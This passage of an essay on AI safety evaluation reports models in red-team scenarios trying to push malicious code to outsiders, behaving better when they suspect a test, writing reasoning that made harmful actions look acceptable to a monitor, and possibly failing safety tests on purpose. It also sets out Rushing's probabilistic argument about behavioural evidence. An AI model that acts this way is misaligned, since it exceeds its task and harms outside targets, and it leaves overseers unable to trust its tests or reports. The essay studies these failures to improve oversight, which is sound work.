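Sincere belief is a better excuse in four other incidents that Anthropic investigated, where Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. But a model that behaves well only when it believes its targets are real can still do harm when it mistakes real targets for simulated ones. OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where models were doing real work. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that nothing around it is real.

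A model's bad reasoning can also mislead the people or programs monitoring it. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one incident because the model's written reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### What a low attack rate can hide

In the larger evaluation, each of the 100 scenarios gave a model a legitimate target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When it did not go that far, they looked in its reasoning for the main reason.

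| Model | Attempted the full attack | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
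| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 stopped mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations would get further. GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the other experiment, where Mythos 5 had already overcome the early obstacles.

Stated reasons are also unreliable. In the 100 scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 usually cited harm or the limits of the task, but they still often continued the attack that Mythos 5 had begun. A model may be more likely to continue a harmful plan than to start one. Opus 4.8's score is probably too low because it ran out of room for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

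Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their behavior was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in 2 percent of samples. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. AISI could not separate this effect from real improvement. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the newer models' results, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

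The problem persists in later models. When Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, internal signs of test awareness were linked to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because the 43 percent could include both choices the model would have made anyway and choices that made it look safer than it is.

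### Rushing's case against ignoring behaviour

Testers also look for dangerous abilities by watching what models do, and some scientists distrust this method because people are quick to see minds in machines. METR reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had prompted the model heavily at every stage, so there was little evidence that it had acted independently or deceived anyone.

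In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, the philosopher Bruce Rushing (2024) argues against a rule that he finds behind much of this distrust. The rule is that behavioural tests provide no evidence that an AI has a general mental ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. For Bender and Koller, that reason would be a connection between words and the things they refer to, and for Gary Marcus it would be internal symbols of the kind he thinks general reasoning requires.

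A crude form of the rule says that success is never evidence of an ability but failure is evidence against it. This breaks a basic requirement of probability. If H is the hypothesis that the system has the ability and E means that it passes the test, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The starting probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after a pass and after a failure, so if failing would lower it, passing must raise it. But the two changes can differ greatly in size. In the earlier exam example, a pass raised the probability from 0.50 to only 0.54, while a failure would have cut it to 0.20.

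Rushing therefore gives the critics a more careful rule. Let A mean that the system has the theoretical feature. The rule then makes four claims:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). Passing alone says nothing about the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If the system has the feature, passing is evidence of the ability.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). If it lacks the feature, failing is evidence against the ability.
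4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). Among systems that pass, having the feature makes the ability more likely.

These look harmless, but together they imply that

P(A | not E) > P(A | E),

so a system that fails is more likely to have the feature than one that passes. The proof compares systems that pass with systems that fail. By claim 1, the ability must be equally common in both groups. By claims 2 and 3, passing goes with a higher chance of the ability both among systems with the feature and among systems without it. By claim 4, systems that pass are more likely to have the ability if they have the feature. If the feature were at least as common among the systems that pass, the ability would have to be more common among them too, which contradicts claim 1. The feature must therefore be rarer among the systems that pass.

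The "strict rule" column below shows this with invented numbers. The other column describes a milder view.

| | Strict rule | Milder caution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the ability with the feature and a pass | 90% | 90% |
| Chance with the feature and a failure | 60% | 50% |
| Chance without the feature but with a pass | 30% | 2% |
| Chance without the feature and with a failure | 10% | 1% |
| Share of passing systems that have the feature | 20% | 11% |
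| Share of failing systems that have the feature | 64% | 9% |
| Overall chance of the ability after a pass | 42% | 11.7% |
| Overall chance of the ability after a failure | 42% | 5.4% |

Rushing points out that, under the strict rule, a rubbish bin's failure to answer a question makes it more likely that the bin connects words with things, while a student's answering it makes it less likely that the student does. The critics think that the feature helps to produce the ability and that the ability helps to produce the behaviour. If so, the behaviour must be some evidence for both. Rushing considers giving up each of the other claims and finds the results just as strange, so he rejects claim 1.

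The argument works against anyone who is unsure whether a system has the feature, but not against someone who is certain that the feature is missing and that the ability requires it. Such a person can dismiss every test the system passes without contradiction, and Bender and Koller come close to this position on models trained only on text. But then nothing the system does could change that person's mind, which is a serious weakness in a claim about how machines work.

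### The milder caution

Most critics would say that behaviour is weak evidence, not that it is no evidence. Rushing considers this too. He supposes that a pass raises the probability of the ability by a tiny amount, ε. It follows that

P(H | E) − P(H | not E) = ε / P(not E).

He then poses a dilemma. If the right-hand side is close to zero, the probability is nearly the same after a pass as after a failure, and he argues that the absurd result follows again in most cases. If it is not close to zero, failure must be extremely rare, so sophisticated behaviour would have to be common.

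The dilemma is much weaker than the first argument. Rushing proves that if passing supports the feature, then a pass must make less difference than the overall gap either among systems with the feature or among systems without it. He thinks this will not hold in most cases, but a critic can readily accept it, and someone who thinks that fluent behaviour reveals almost nothing about a system without the right mechanism already does.

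The "milder caution" column describes such a critic. If half of all systems pass, a pass raises the chance of the ability from about 8.5 to 11.7 percent and makes the feature slightly more likely, as it should. Claims 2, 3 and 4 all hold, and sophisticated behaviour is not commonplace. The milder view is consistent, so whether it is right depends on the test and the system.

Rushing's main example of the milder view is the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, but her claim was narrower. She wrote in 2023 that until researchers understand the mechanisms inside LLMs, the systems' successes and failures are weak evidence for or against the claim that they can serve as models of human language. In the passage Rushing quotes, Bender and Koller advised designing better tests, writing that scientists must be "extra careful in devising evaluations".

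The milder view goes wrong if people apply it equally to every test. The altered exam in the earlier example gave strong evidence of the general rule without anyone looking inside the system.

Rushing's own proposal avoids this. He recommends listing the causal models that might explain the behaviour and weighting each by its probability:

P(H | E) = the sum, over every model M, of P(H | E, M) × P(M | E).

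The exam example did this with two models, a general rule and a shortcut. The weights also change with the evidence, so scientists should doubt a theory when a machine behaves in a way the theory ruled out. Rushing wants safety testers to learn from cognitive science, and cognitive scientists to revise their theories in response to such behaviour.

This is good advice, but the calculation is only as good as the list of models. Before Pfungst saw von Osten's head move, a careful observer who had ruled out deliberate signals would have given too much weight to the idea that Hans could calculate.

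### Tests that hide an ability

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* in the 1990s for refusing in advance to accept that animals share traits with humans. In his 2016 book *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?*, he describes gibbons that seemed less intelligent than other apes because they failed to pull in food using strings that lay on the floor. Gibbons' hands are suited to swinging from branches, which makes it hard for them to pick things up from a flat surface. When the zoologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height in the 1960s, the gibbons solved the problem.

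Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar *anthropocentric bias* in judgements of LLMs. People may assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, as the gibbons' first testers did, or they may dismiss a successful method because humans do not use it.

Models can fail a grammar test for the same reason the gibbons failed theirs. Researchers can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or they can check whether it assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to an almost identical incorrect one. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found in 2023 that asking directly generally gave worse results. To answer the direct question, a model must not only know the grammar but also understand the question and report a judgement. Similarly, when models found the right rule in the visual puzzles but misread the picture, the results hid their ability to find the rule.

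The analogy with gibbons is limited because a gibbon has no reason to hide its skill with strings, whereas an AI that recognises a safety test might fail on purpose. Rushing mentions this worry but does not pursue it, because his subject is people who overestimate what machines can do. An overseer cannot ignore it, since a deliberate failure produces the same score as a genuine one.

### How the costs differ

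An overseer could overestimate and underestimate the same model. Someone impressed by Mythos 5's answers about harm might have let it work unsupervised, especially if they also assumed that a text predictor could not carry out a serious attack.

The costs of these mistakes call for different standards of evidence. Suppose that letting a model work unsupervised brings a benefit B if its judgement is safe and a loss L if it is not, and that p is the probability that its judgement is safe. Trust is worthwhile when

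p × B > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, p has to exceed 0.99. For a dangerous ability, let q be the probability that the model has it, C the cost of precautions and D the damage they would prevent. Precautions are worthwhile when

q × D > C, which means q > C / D.

If the damage would be 50 times the cost, q only has to exceed 0.02. The figures are invented, but they show why a probability of 0.54 could be more than enough to justify precautions and still be far too low to justify trust.

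Precautions still have drawbacks. Rushing notes that critics fear tests will flag harmless models, which could hold back useful tools or distract from harm that models already do. If these drawbacks (C) were nearly as bad as the harm that precautions are meant to prevent (D), weak evidence of a dangerous ability would no longer justify acting.

The kind of ability matters as well as how likely a model is to have it. Safe judgement requires something like understanding, in the working sense used here, because it has to hold up in situations nobody tested. A dangerous ability doesn't require this, since malicious code that a model put together from half-understood patterns can still do damage. Showing that the model took a shortcut would not make the code less harmful.

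### What to ask for before extending trust

UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing what it will do when it has the opportunity, and calls the second significantly harder. An overseer deciding whether to trust a model's judgement needs to know what the model will do.

The overseer should not rely only on the model's answers to questions about ethics. The overseer should also ask for records of the model doing the kind of work it would do unsupervised, including long tasks where it gets stuck and a harmful route would help. Some runs should make that route easy, so that the overseer does not mistake inability for restraint. Others should change a fact that ought to matter, such as whether the target is a real person, to see whether the model behaves differently. Developers should also report how the model's behavior differs when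 it suspects it is being tested.

The number of runs matters because even rare misconduct can do great harm. Opus 5.5 attempted no full attacks in 300 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 percent. At that rate, 100,000 similar tasks could include about 1,000 attacks. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests, because the 300 runs used only 100 scenarios and actual work will include situations unlike any of them.

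No amount of testing rules out a failure, so the overseer should also ask what would stop one. A monitor should check the model's actions against an independent record of what the model is allowed to access, without relying on the model's own account. Limits on access can prevent harm even if the model reasons badly, much as Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. AISI says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

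One clear demonstration of a dangerous ability is usually enough to justify precautions. The overseer should first find out how much help people gave the model, as Mitchell did with GPT-4, and whether the success depended on something that exists only in the test.

A failure needs more scrutiny before anyone relies on it. Testers should turn off safeguards that might hide the ability, in an environment the model cannot escape. They should give the model enough time and memory, try several forms of the task, and look for signs that it failed on purpose. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has the ability, and that a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would pass a careless test only 40 percent of the time, a failure still leaves a 13 percent chance that it has the ability. If such a model would pass a thorough test 95 percent of the time, a failure leaves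 about a 1.2 percent chance. If precautions are worthwhile above a 2 percent chance, as in the example above, only a failure on the thorough test would justify going without them.
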